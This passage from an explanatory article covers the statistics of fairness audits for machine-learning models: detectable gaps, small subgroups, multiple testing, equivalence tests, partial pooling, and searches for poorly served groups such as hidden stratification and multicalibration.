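2. The variances add, so the gap has a variance of 0.5/n and a standard error of √(0.5/n), or about 0.707/√n.
3. The gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
4. The observed gap falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap only 20% of the time. The true gap must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

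Multiplying 2.80 by 0.707/√n gives

minimum detectable difference ≈ 1.98 / √n

| People in each group | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people. With 100 people per group, a test would miss a true gap of 10 percentage points about 70% of the time.

If the groups differ in size, the formula becomes 1.40 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), and the result depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With groups of 100 and 100,000 people, the minimum detectable difference is still 14 points.

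*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formula that also allows for different rates, and shows that an auditor who can choose whom to sample should sample each group in proportion to its standard deviation. If one group's selection rate is about 50% and the other's is about 10%, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so five eighths of the sample should come from the first group. This takes about 6% fewer people than sampling the groups equally.

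**Error rates need more data than selection rates.** Only the people a metric covers count towards n, and the true positive rate covers only those who have the outcome. If 5% of patients return to hospital, two groups of 1,000 patients include only 50 such people each, and the minimum detectable difference is 28 percentage points, compared with 6 if all the patients counted. In an example with US census data, Singh and colleagues found that an audit of true positive rates needed about 1.6 times as many people as an audit of selection rates.

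The hospital model described earlier had a true positive rate of 60% in both groups, based on 20 returning patients in one and 40 in the other. With so few patients, a test would usually detect a gap only if it were about 38 percentage points or more.

### An audit that could not detect most of its own gaps

*KAISEN* tested an audit procedure on 12,000 simulated patients for each of 16 diseases and 15 attributes such as age, income and housing. It measured the gaps between groups in true positive rates and in false positive rates, and used the larger of the two.

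The age gap of 0.113 mentioned earlier was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the outcome in the test data, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 0.329 or more. We can therefore conclude very little about whether the model treated age groups alike.

For 12 of the 15 attributes, the observed gap was smaller than the detectable gap, but seven of those 12 still had significant gaps for every disease. This happened because the detectable gap is calculated only from the positives in the smallest group, while the significance test also uses the larger groups and false positive rates. The detectable gap is therefore a rough guide to which null findings may be unreliable, and falling below it is not a reason to dismiss a significant gap.

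Attributes also rank differently by significance than by the size of the gap. Race had a larger gap than food security (0.274 versus 0.185) but was significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases, while food security was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine positives, compared with 123 for the smaller food-security group. Across the attributes, the number of diseases with a significant result correlated more strongly with the gap divided by the detectable gap (rank correlation 0.78) than with the gap itself (0.56).

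The problem was worst for combinations of attributes. Race combined with insurance had the largest average gap, 0.703, but its smallest group had only about three positives. For a group that small, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 1.02, which is larger than any possible gap.

### Groups too small to reveal unfair treatment

Subgroups in ordinary data sets quickly become too small to show a difference. Herlihy and colleagues drew a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women. Only 620 of these women were over 80, and six of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender, eight had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

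Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, worked out how small is too small. Their method compares a group's selection rate with everyone else's and uses a different calculation depending on the data:

1. Count the people selected and rejected, inside and outside the group.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, compute an ordinary confidence interval for the gap.
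3. Otherwise, use a Bayesian method. Start with a prior that favours no particular rates, update it with the counts, draw many plausible pairs of rates, and take the middle 95% of the resulting gaps.
4. Report a violation if the interval excludes zero.

They then calculated how many members of a group a model must reject before this test finds a disadvantage.

| Share of the population rejected | Rejections needed in a group of 10 |
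|---|---|
| 30% | 6 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% | 9 |

If a model rejects 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members to show a significantly higher rejection rate, and at that size the model must reject all of them. If everyone in a group of 35 had the same 90% chance of rejection as the rest of the population, the model would still reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time. A hiring tool that selects 10% of applicants could therefore reject all 30 applicants from one group without producing a significant result.

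A fixed threshold avoids this limit only because it ignores chance. Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a rule that flags any gap above 10 points, using 20 random splits of the COMPAS criminal-risk data. For one small group, the rule flagged a violation in about half the splits, depending on which people were in the test set. In the Adult data set of census income records, the gap for a large group was statistically significant in their test, but the rule missed it because it was under 10 points. Their test compares the gap with zero, so it doesn't show whether the gap was large enough to matter.

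*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling a group "unresolved" when it shows no significant gap. In its simulation, the true positive rate of some groups was 15 points too low. The test detected this gap in about 9% of runs when a group had five positives and about 95% when it had 120. The paper also recommends publishing each group's observed gap, confidence interval and size, together with the minimum detectable difference.

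When a group's sample is too small to show a difference, an auditor can collect more data, pool the group with similar ones, or rely on safeguards that do not depend on statistical significance. If there is reason to suspect harm, the auditor can also examine how the decision procedure works, which features it uses, and how people apply it.

### How noise creates gaps

Small samples can also show a difference by chance where none exists, as with the narrow age bands described earlier. If a model's true selection rate is 50% in every group, the gap between the highest and lowest observed rates averages about 6 or 7 points with four groups of 250 people, but about 50 points with 50 groups of 20.

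Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that noise inflates the usual summaries of many gaps, including the largest gap and the average distance from the mean. Chance raises some rates and lowers others, but both kinds of error tend to spread the groups out. For the variance, the inflation has a simple formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

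An analyst can therefore subtract an estimate of the last term. Suppose a model selects 23, 29, 22 and 26 people from four groups of 50.

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Observed rates | 46%, 58%, 44%, 52% |
| Largest gap | 14 points |
| Variance of the observed rates | 0.0040 |
| Average sampling variance, p(1 − p)/50 | 0.0049 |
| Estimated true variance | −0.0009, reported as 0 |

The rates vary slightly less than we would expect from chance alone. If each group had 500 members and the observed rates stayed the same, the sampling variance would be only 0.0005. The estimated true variance would then be 0.0035, which is a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

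*Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) notes that negative estimates are conventionally replaced with zero, although the estimator is unbiased only without this step. It adds that the inflation differs between groupings. A fine grouping can look less fair than a coarse one just because its groups are smaller. An estimate of zero does not prove equality, because it has its own margin of error.

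Analysts usually find that margin with the bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the summary. But Lum and colleagues found that resampling adds more noise to the noise already in the sample, so the resulting intervals often miss the true value. Their "double-corrected" estimator removes both kinds of noise. On the Adult data, where some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, the summaries showed significant disparities before correction but not after.

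Treating noise as unfairness can damage a model. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* trained models on a German credit data set of 1,000 people, in which almost no group had a significant gap. A strong penalty on every observed gap raised the model's log loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as giving everyone a 50% chance. A penalty that applied mainly to significant gaps left the log loss almost unchanged.

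### Testing many groups

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. With 32 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Himmelreich and colleagues counted 2,592 groups for a plausible European case. Testing each of them would produce about 130 false alarms even if the model had no gaps between groups.

One suggested safeguard against false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32 tests, each gap must be significant at the 0.16% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it raises the minimum detectable difference by about 43%, so the audit needs about twice as many people to detect the same gap.

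The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. The analyst sorts the p-values of the k tests from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/k, the second with 2 × 5%/k and so on. The analyst then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that group and every group before it. This aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups below 5%. With this correction, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* still found significant gaps in true positive rates for about 61 of 221 groups in the Adult data, but for an average of only 0.3 of 31 groups in the German credit data.

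Both corrections reduce the risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, but they also make null findings more common, so the added strictness doesn't strengthen a claim that the model is fair. Both also assume that the analyst fixed the list of groups in advance, so an algorithm that searches for badly treated groups needs other guarantees.

### Reporting a confidence interval

The simplest remedy is to report a confidence interval for every gap. An interval from −1 to 2 points and one from −25 to 26 both include zero, but only the first rules out a large gap.

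The interval should be for the gap between the groups. Readers often check whether the two groups' separate intervals overlap, which is a poor test of whether the groups differ. If a model selects 47.5% of 1,000 people in one group and 52.5% of 1,000 in another, the separate intervals are about 44.4% to 50.6% and 49.4% to 55.6%. These overlap, but the interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points, which excludes zero.

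In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in false negative rates by race, age and gender (p = 0.47). Because the intervals were wide, they rightly concluded that the sample was too small to be conclusive, not that the model performed equally well for every group.

If the standard error is wrong, the confidence interval will be too. Huang and Hooker examined a common audit of insurance prices, which uses regression to compare what people with similar risks pay. The usual standard error formula treats the part of each price that the regression doesn't predict as random noise. But a pricing algorithm normally gives the same customer the same price every time, so that part exists because the regression can't fully reproduce the algorithm. In data on quoted premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois, some of the correct standard errors were larger than the usual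 ones and others were smaller, by a factor of up to 2.6.

The error was worse in a test for proxy discrimination, in which a rating factor stands in for race. This test measures how much the factor's estimated effect changes when the regression also includes race. The usual formula for the uncertainty in that change assumes the two estimates are independent. But both come from the same prices, so they tend to err in the same direction, and the formula overstates the uncertainty. With the usual formula, the test flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the correct formula, the change was statistically significant for all of them and exceeded the audit's threshold for 16. The data covered postcodes rather than individuals and used an estimate of race, so Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not a verdict on any insurer.

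### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption. The analyst chooses a margin δ, assumes that the true gap is at least that large in one direction or the other, and looks for evidence against this. The standard method uses two one-sided tests:

1. Test whether the gap is significantly above −δ.
2. Test whether the gap is significantly below +δ.
3. Conclude that the gap is within the margin only if both tests succeed.

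*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that running both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end. Running two tests requires no correction because both must succeed.

In the New York hiring example, the gap between men and women was 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.98 points. The 90% interval is 1.0 ± 1.645 × 1.98, or from −2.3 to 4.2 points. If the applicants were a random sample, the audit would show that the gap is smaller than 5 points, but not that it is smaller than 4.

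The table applies a 5-point margin to four hypothetical audits with selection rates near 50%.

| People in each group | Observed gap | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 points | −11.6 to 11.6 | No | Unresolved |
| 2,000 | 1 point | −1.6 to 3.6 | No | Within the margin |
| 20,000 | 2 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Within the margin |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 7.4 to 12.6 | Yes | Outside the margin |

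A significance test would give the first two audits the same result, although only the second provides evidence of near-equality. It would also group the third with the fourth. Huang and Hooker make this distinction in their protocol, which has three verdicts: Pass, Fail and Insufficient Information.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. For an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 5 points, an audit needs about 1,700 people per group if the true gap is zero and about 3,400 if it is 2 points.

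**Choosing the margin.** No calculation can determine how large a gap is acceptable. Where a regulation sets a tolerance, Huang and Hooker take the margin from it. If the tolerance is a ratio, the allowed gap in percentage points depends on the selection rate. The four-fifths rule allows a gap of 10 points when the higher selection rate is 50%, but only 2 points when it is 10%.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), which covers tests that compare whole distributions, proposes calculating the margin from the data as the smallest effect the test would detect with a chosen power. This is a bad way to set a fairness standard, because a smaller sample would get a wider margin. With 100 people per group and 80% power, an auditor could declare a gap of nearly 20 points acceptable. The paper also found that one type of equivalence test can wrongly declare too many unequal cases equivalent when the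 margin is small. A resampling version controlled this error better but had less power.

An analyst who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make almost any audit pass. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* therefore recommends fixing the margin beforehand and reporting the interval with it. Readers who prefer a stricter margin can then check whether the result still holds.

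### Who has to prove what

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests that place the burden of proof on opposite sides. Both ask whether a model performs well enough for every group, where "enough" is a fixed standard c, such as 70% accuracy. For each group G with n members and observed accuracy m(G), they calculate

m(G) ± 1.64 × √(m(G) × (1 − m(G)) / n)

The optimist assumes that the model is fair and rejects this only if the upper limit for some group is below c. The pessimist assumes that the model is unfair and rejects this only if the lower limit for every group is above c. With c set at 70%, one group could produce these verdicts:

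| Correct predictions | Lower and upper limits | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 (60%) | 35% and 85% | Fair | Unfair |
| 60 of 100 (60%) | 52% and 68% | Unfair | Unfair |
| 8 of 10 (80%) | 59% and 100% | Fair | Unfair |
| 80 of 100 (80%) | 73% and 87% | Fair | Fair |

With 100 people, the accuracy decides the verdict. With 10, the burden of proof does.

The optimist's test can discourage developers from collecting data on a group, because they cannot fail the test for a group they have no data on. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in 18 data sets by gradually adding data on the group closest to failing. The optimist's score tended to rise instead of fall. But they also trained the models on the added data, which probably improved them. An auditor who collects data only to evaluate a finished model would not get that benefit, so the incentive to avoid collecting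 it remains.

The pessimist's test encourages data collection, but it can be impossible to pass. A group needs about 200 people for an observed accuracy of 75% to pass a 70% standard. An audit of 2,592 groups would need more than half a million people, and some groups would still fail by chance.

When there are many groups, the optimist's test needs a correction such as Bonferroni's, because a single false alarm is enough to fail the model. The pessimist's test needs no correction, because if one group is truly below the standard, the model can pass only if that group passes by luck. The chance of this is at most about 5%, however many other groups there are.

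The formula fails for tiny groups. In one data set, a single person determined the pessimist's score of −0.11, an impossible accuracy. The reverse error is more dangerous. If a model is right about the only member of a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero and a lower limit of 100%, so even the pessimist would be satisfied. In the same case, the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, gives a lower limit of 27%.

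Who should bear the burden of proof depends on the purpose of the audit. Singh and colleagues think an outside auditor should normally have to prove unfairness, while a company's internal auditors may prefer to start by assuming the model is unfair, so that they can conclude it is fair if the evidence rejects that assumption. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest the pessimist's test where the ethical risks are high. Neither test shows that an attribute makes no difference, since a model that is 75% accurate for one group and 99% accurate for another can meet a 70% standard for both.

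### Partial pooling

The methods so far estimate each group's rate from that group's data alone. Partial pooling also uses data from other groups. In its simplest form, it moves each group's observed rate towards the overall rate:

estimate = overall rate + w × (observed rate − overall rate)

where w = true variance between groups / (true variance between groups + sampling variance of this group's rate).

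Suppose the overall selection rate is 50% and the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. For a group of 25 people, an observed rate of 70% has a sampling variance of about 0.01, so the weight on the observed rate is w = 0.0025 / 0.0125 = 0.2 and the estimated true rate is 54%. For a group of 2,500 with the same observed rate, w is 0.96 and the estimate is 69%.

Herlihy and colleagues developed a more flexible version, called structured regression:

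1. Compute each group's observed rate and estimate its sampling variance.
2. Describe each group by its race, age and gender, by its exact combination of the three, and by other characteristics such as its members' average number of earlier hospital visits.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the groups' rates from these descriptions, giving more weight to groups with more precise rates. Add a penalty for large coefficients.
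4. Choose the strength of the penalty by testing predictions on data left out of the fit.

The regression reproduces each group's observed rate when there is no penalty and gives every group the same rate when the penalty is very strong. With a penalty between these extremes, an estimate for older Hispanic women can draw on data about other older people, other Hispanic people and other women.

They tested the method on 20 samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions, so that they could compare the estimates with the rates in the full data. Structured regression was much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. Two older pooling methods had similar accuracy but no standard way to produce such intervals.

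Pooling that narrows the interval by 20% is useful, but a separate estimate could match it with only about 56% more data. For a subgroup of six patients, that means three or four more patients.

The method works best when groups that share an attribute have similar rates and the effects of attributes roughly add up. In the example where a model selects only Black men and white women, the overall rates by race and gender are all 50%. The regression would therefore tend to move the estimates for the four combinations towards 50%, and if the groups were small, it could remove much of the gap between them. With enough data it would recover the true rates, because it includes a term for each exact combination, but analysts use the method because the groups are small.

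Pooling makes group estimates more accurate on average because it reduces noise, but it also biases them towards each other. An analyst who reports that pooled estimates are close together should therefore also report the unpooled rates and how strongly the method pulled the estimates together.

### What merging groups gains and loses

Merging groups is the extreme form of pooling because it assigns all their members the same rate. It always makes the estimate more precise, but whether it helps find a gap depends on where the gap is.

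Suppose a data set has eight groups of 250 people, and a model selects 50% of people in seven of them and 30% in the eighth. The table compares the group that contains the affected people with everyone else.

| Number of groups | People in the affected group | Gap from everyone else | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 250 | 20 points | 9.5 points |
| 4 | 500 | 10 points | 7.2 points |
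| 2 | 1,000 | 5 points | 6.3 points |

Each merger of groups halves the gap but lowers the minimum detectable difference by much less. The test would almost certainly detect the gap with eight groups but would miss it about 40% of the time with two.

Suppose instead that the model selects 50% of people in four of the groups and 42% in the other four. Each disadvantaged group is only 4.6 points below everyone else, because the comparison includes the other three disadvantaged groups. That gap is well below the minimum detectable difference of 9.5 points. If the analyst merges the four disadvantaged groups, the gap is the full 8 points, which exceeds the new minimum of 6.3 points.

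Merging therefore helps when the model treats the merged groups alike and hurts when it does not, but whether it treats them alike is often what the audit is meant to find out. An analyst needs a reason, independent of the results, to expect similar treatment. Even then, a precise estimate for the merged group does not show how the model treats each group within it.

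## Algorithms that search for the groups

An analyst who does not know which people a model performs badly for can search for them instead of choosing the groups in advance. Some methods look for clusters of similar cases. Others check every group in a stated family, such as all combinations of race, sex and age. FairGroups does a small search of this kind by choosing cut-points on skin tone.

### Hidden stratification

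*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" to mean unrecognised groups in the data that can affect how well a model performs. Its main example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, so it was worse at finding untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

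If drains were equally common among men and women, a comparison by sex could miss this failure. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues more generally that, in medical imaging, the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to the records that developers have.

Reviewing errors by hand takes a specialist's time and depends on what the specialist notices. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried a simple clustering algorithm on the model's internal features. It produced one cluster with many errors, in which 17% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, and another with few errors, in which 84% did. An analyst comparing images from the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference in drains.

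### One search, step by step

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for groups in a set of 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a model on 80% of the images to recognise an enlarged heart, and divided the rest equally between a validation set and a test set. The search had five steps:

1. Represent each image as a list of numbers. These came from CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on pictures and captions, and from the X-ray model's own predictions.
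2. Sort the validation images into 15 clusters with similar numbers.
3. Assign each test image to one of those clusters, and compute the metrics for each cluster.
4. Compare each cluster with all the other test images, correcting for the number of tests.
5. Describe each cluster by finding which recorded attributes are unusually common in it.

CLIP matters because the X-ray model's own features may omit what distinguishes a badly served group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore variables irrelevant to their task, so clustering a network's internal features can miss groups that differ in those variables.

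Fresh data in step 3 guard against groups that stand out only by chance. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for everyone, and an analyst examines 100 groups of 50 people. The worst group's measured accuracy will be about 66% by chance alone. In a new sample, the same group's accuracy would be about 80%.

Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups taken from patient records, such as women, Black patients and people over 60. But the share of patients with an enlarged heart varied more across the discovered groups, from 8% to 61%, compared with 10% to 24% across the record groups. The model correctly classifies 94% of patients without an enlarged heart but only 47% of those with one, so its accuracy falls as the share with one rises. If those two rates were the same in every group, differences in that share would still make accuracy range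 from about 0.65 to 0.90 across the discovered groups.

Bissoto and colleagues reply that the true positive rate, which does not depend on the base rate, also varied, from 10% to 98%. However, the clusters partly reflect the model's predictions, and this affects the true positive rate too. The least accurate cluster consists almost entirely of images that the model called positive. In such a cluster, the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both close to 100%, and accuracy is close to the base rate, which is 61% here. Gathering the positive predictions into a few clusters also lowers the true positive rate in the others.

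The three least accurate clusters all contain unusually many positive predictions. Accuracy across the other clusters ranges only from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than across the record groups. The study is therefore weak evidence that groups found by a search show larger disparities than groups defined by patient records. Repeating the study without the model's predictions in step 1 would be a better test.

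The study's validation on artificial data is more convincing. The researchers added two marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each appeared in 80% of the training images with the disease and 20% of those without it, so that the model would learn to rely on them. The search received no information about the marks but still separated all four combinations of them. The marks were deliberately conspicuous, so the method might do less well with subtler differences.

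### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a model's probabilities to be accurate for every group in a stated family of groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2017. Their paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, shows why calibration for a few large groups is too weak. Suppose half the members of a group are certain to repay a loan and the other half are certain not to. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance is calibrated for the group as a whole but badly wrong about both halves.

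A model is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group G in the family and every predicted probability v,

|average true probability among members of G with prediction v − v| ≤ α

The definition exempts a small share of each group, because some predictions are too rare to check. A developer can correct an existing model to meet it as follows:

1. Sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
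2. For each group and bin with enough people, compare the average prediction with the share of people for whom the outcome occurs.
3. If the two differ by more than α, shift those people's predictions by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such difference remains.

The steps repeat because a correction for one group can create an error in another that overlaps with it. The process must still end, because each correction lowers the average squared error, which starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0. Correcting a difference of d for a share w of people lowers that error by w × d². If every correction applies to at least 1% of people and removes a difference of at least 5 percentage points, there can be at most 1 / (0.01 × 0.05²) = 40,000 corrections.

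The corrections make predictions more accurate, but *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that they also make the model more complex. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), the program stores the corrections as a list and applies them in order to each new case. A separate correction step also uses data that could have helped to train the model. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which models with ordinary calibration came closer to multicalibration than models corrected with data set aside for correction.

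Multicalibration does not equalise error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on exactly 80% of days in the first and 20% in the second. The forecasts are calibrated for both cities, but on dry days the forecast chance of rain is still 80% in the first city and 20% in the second. Multicalibration also uses the recorded outcomes as they are, so it cannot correct for unfairness in how people produced the data.

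### Certifying and flagging groups

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides statistical guarantees for audits of many groups. Its "certifying" procedure gives a bound on the gap for every group, and all the bounds are correct at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Its "flagging" procedure lists groups whose gap appears to exceed a tolerance, and controls the expected share of false alarms on the list. Certifying has the stricter guarantee because Cherian and Candès consider it worse to wrongly call a group safe than to wrongly flag it.

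Certifying uses the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement.
2. For each group, compute how far its gap moves from the original estimate, scaled to allow for the group's size.
3. Record the largest movement in any group.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times, and find the value that 95% of the recorded movements do not exceed.
5. Convert that value into a margin of error for each group, which is wider for smaller groups.

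When groups overlap, their estimates tend to move together. The bootstrap takes this into account, so it can give narrower margins than a Bonferroni correction.

An auditor flags groups by testing whether each gap exceeds the tolerance and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Cherian and Candès did this for 6,781 defendants in the COMPAS data, using combinations of race, sex and age. They looked for false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above average and flagged nearly every group of people under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone could not have shown.

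They also examined how often defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The company behind COMPAS had argued that the tool was fair because this rate was similar across races. The audit flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 because their rates were more than 5 points below average, which means a high-risk rating was less likely to be right for them.

If the groups are not known in advance, Cherian and Candès suggest using one part of the data to find them, for example with a decision tree, and the other part to test them. The guarantees hold exactly only in large samples. In simulations with 200 cases, limits that should all have been correct together in 90% of trials were all correct in 81% to 87%.

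Differing base rates can also distort this kind of search. In *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023) developed a method that scans combinations of attributes for gaps in error rates that remain after adjusting for base rates.

### Combining demographics with image conditions

A family of groups can also be defined partly by the conditions in which a model is used. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, combined demographic attributes such as race and age with image conditions such as brightness and sharpness. They tested two models that classify faces as male or female, each on three data sets. In the test with the largest gap, the model was right for 92.34% of all images and 86.59% of the brightest ones, but only 65.91% of images in one combination of demographics and image conditions. Across the six tests, accuracy for the worst group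 was 7.5 to 26.4 percentage points below overall accuracy.

The paper gives no confidence intervals and does not state its minimum group size. An accuracy of 65.91% is consistent with 29 correct answers out of 44, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 78%. If the model were 92% accurate for everyone, a result this low would be very unlikely to occur by chance, even among several hundred groups of that size. But the researchers selected this group for its low accuracy and measured that accuracy on the same images, so its true accuracy is probably higher.

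They then tried six ways of correcting the models. None was best in every test, and some lowered the worst group's accuracy. One method, Group DRO, trains a model to reduce its error on whichever group has the highest error. It cut the largest gap from 26.4 to 16.7 points, but almost a third of that improvement came from a drop in overall accuracy.

### Which groups to use when correcting a model

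Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that bias corrections can fail because they use the wrong groups. They built data sets in which a misleading feature usually accompanied the outcome during training but not during testing. In one, the outcome was fluid around the lungs and the misleading feature was a pacemaker. The link held for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. A model that relies on pacemakers will perform differently for men and women in such data, although sex is not the cause.

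Giving men and women different weights in training does not help, because the link remains at 95% and 80%. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of pacemaker and disease removes the link overall. Depending on the choice of groups, the AUC changed by about +0.07 to −0.08 compared with no correction.

The table shows accuracy across the groups that had the gap, which correspond to men and women in the X-ray example. Each figure is the average of two correction methods.

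| Groups used to correct the model | Accuracy for the worse-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The groups with the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Misleading feature and outcome | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three combined | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The gaps varied by several points between training runs, so the differences in the last column are uncertain. The worse-served group's accuracy gains of 7 to 9 points are clearer. An analyst who finds a gap between men and women should therefore look for its cause before using sex to correct the model.

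A search might help find that cause. Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers in one of their worst clusters and retrained the model to do better on that cluster. Its balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases (the average of its accuracy on people with and without the disease) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement could be due to chance.

### What a clean search proves

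A search that finds no gap shows only that no group in the searched family, of the sizes examined, had a detectable gap on the chosen metric. A badly served group may lie outside that family. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the gaps they found were similar in size, but the groups were different. Four of the 15 new clusters were associated with lung diseases, compared with none of the original ones.

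Clustering can also split aTposorly served group between clusters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied their clustering algorithm to X-rays of bones and joints. The model was much better at detecting abnormalities in images that contained metal hardware. Hardware appeared in 29% of the abnormal images in one cluster and 26% in the other. Even if the model's accuracy differed by 40 percentage points between images with and without hardware, it would differ by only about 1 point between the two clusters.

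A search can miss a gap that an ordinary comparison finds. The heart model had a true positive rate of 60% for Black patients, compared with 47% overall, but none of the 15 original clusters was strongly associated with Black patients, so someone who looked only at the clusters would have missed the gap.

Large families of groups are also computationally hard to search. Kearns and colleagues showed that no efficient method can be expected to find the worst-treated group in every case. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an efficient method with guarantees for a restricted version of the problem, but also proves strong limits on extending it to richer families of groups.

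An auditor can make a search that finds no gaps more informative by checking whether it also finds gaps added to the data on purpose, as with the hospital tag and vertical lines. Adding gaps of several sizes would show the smallest one that the search usually finds, which serves the same purpose as a minimum detectable difference.

### Where to stop dividing people

Each attribute added to a search divides people into smaller groups. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, object that it is unclear when an analyst should stop considering further combinations.

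Dividing the groups far enough leaves one person in each. A model's accuracy for that person on a single decision is either 0% or 100%, so any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a gap of 100 points between groups. Equal accuracy at this level would require a model to be right about everyone or wrong about everyone.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues stop earlier by setting two conditions. A group must be large enough to measure, and a reasonably simple rule must be able to identify its members from the available data. The second condition excludes groups that can be identified only once the outcomes are known. In the rain example, it would rule out a complaint from the wetter city's mayor that the forecasts overstated the chance of rain on days that turned out dry, because nobody could have known in advance which days those would be.

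This is a good principle because it distinguishes errors that a developer could have avoided from bad luck. The auditor still has to decide how simple the rules must be and how small a group can be. For example, the auditor could limit the rules to combinations of up to four attributes, but a limit of five would be just as defensible.

### Groups without social meaning

A search may find a group that nobody would recognise as one, such as people with a certain skin tone photographed in bright light. Researchers disagree about whether poor results for such a group are unfair or merely inaccurate.

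*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) limits group fairness to groups that represent plausible causes of inequality, as race does in a racist society. It argues that this limit makes it harder to choose arbitrary groups to make the results look equal, and that inequalities among very many fine-grained groups are hard to judge morally. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adopts a similar limit because theories of discrimination focus on socially salient groups, those that matter in how society treats people.

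*Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) allows any "morally arbitrary" trait, meaning one that does not justify unequal treatment, to define a group when assessing unfairness. On this view, people photographed in bright light could have a fairness claim, because lighting does not justify treating them worse.

The law has mostly followed the narrower view. According to *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), which argues for protecting groups created by algorithms, most legal scholars think a group must be socially salient to qualify for protection. Some would add new groups that suffer in ways similar to traditional ones.

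The dispute often makes little practical difference to a developer, because a model that misses untreated collapsed lungs is dangerous whether or not the patients form a social group. It matters more when someone brings a discrimination claim, or when improving results for one group would make them worse for another.

A group with no social meaning can also explain a gap between socially meaningful groups. If untreated collapsed lungs were more common in one ethnic group than in another, a comparison by ethnicity would show a gap, much as a penalty for dialect can appear as a race gap. Finding the cause would require comparing patients with and without a chest drain.
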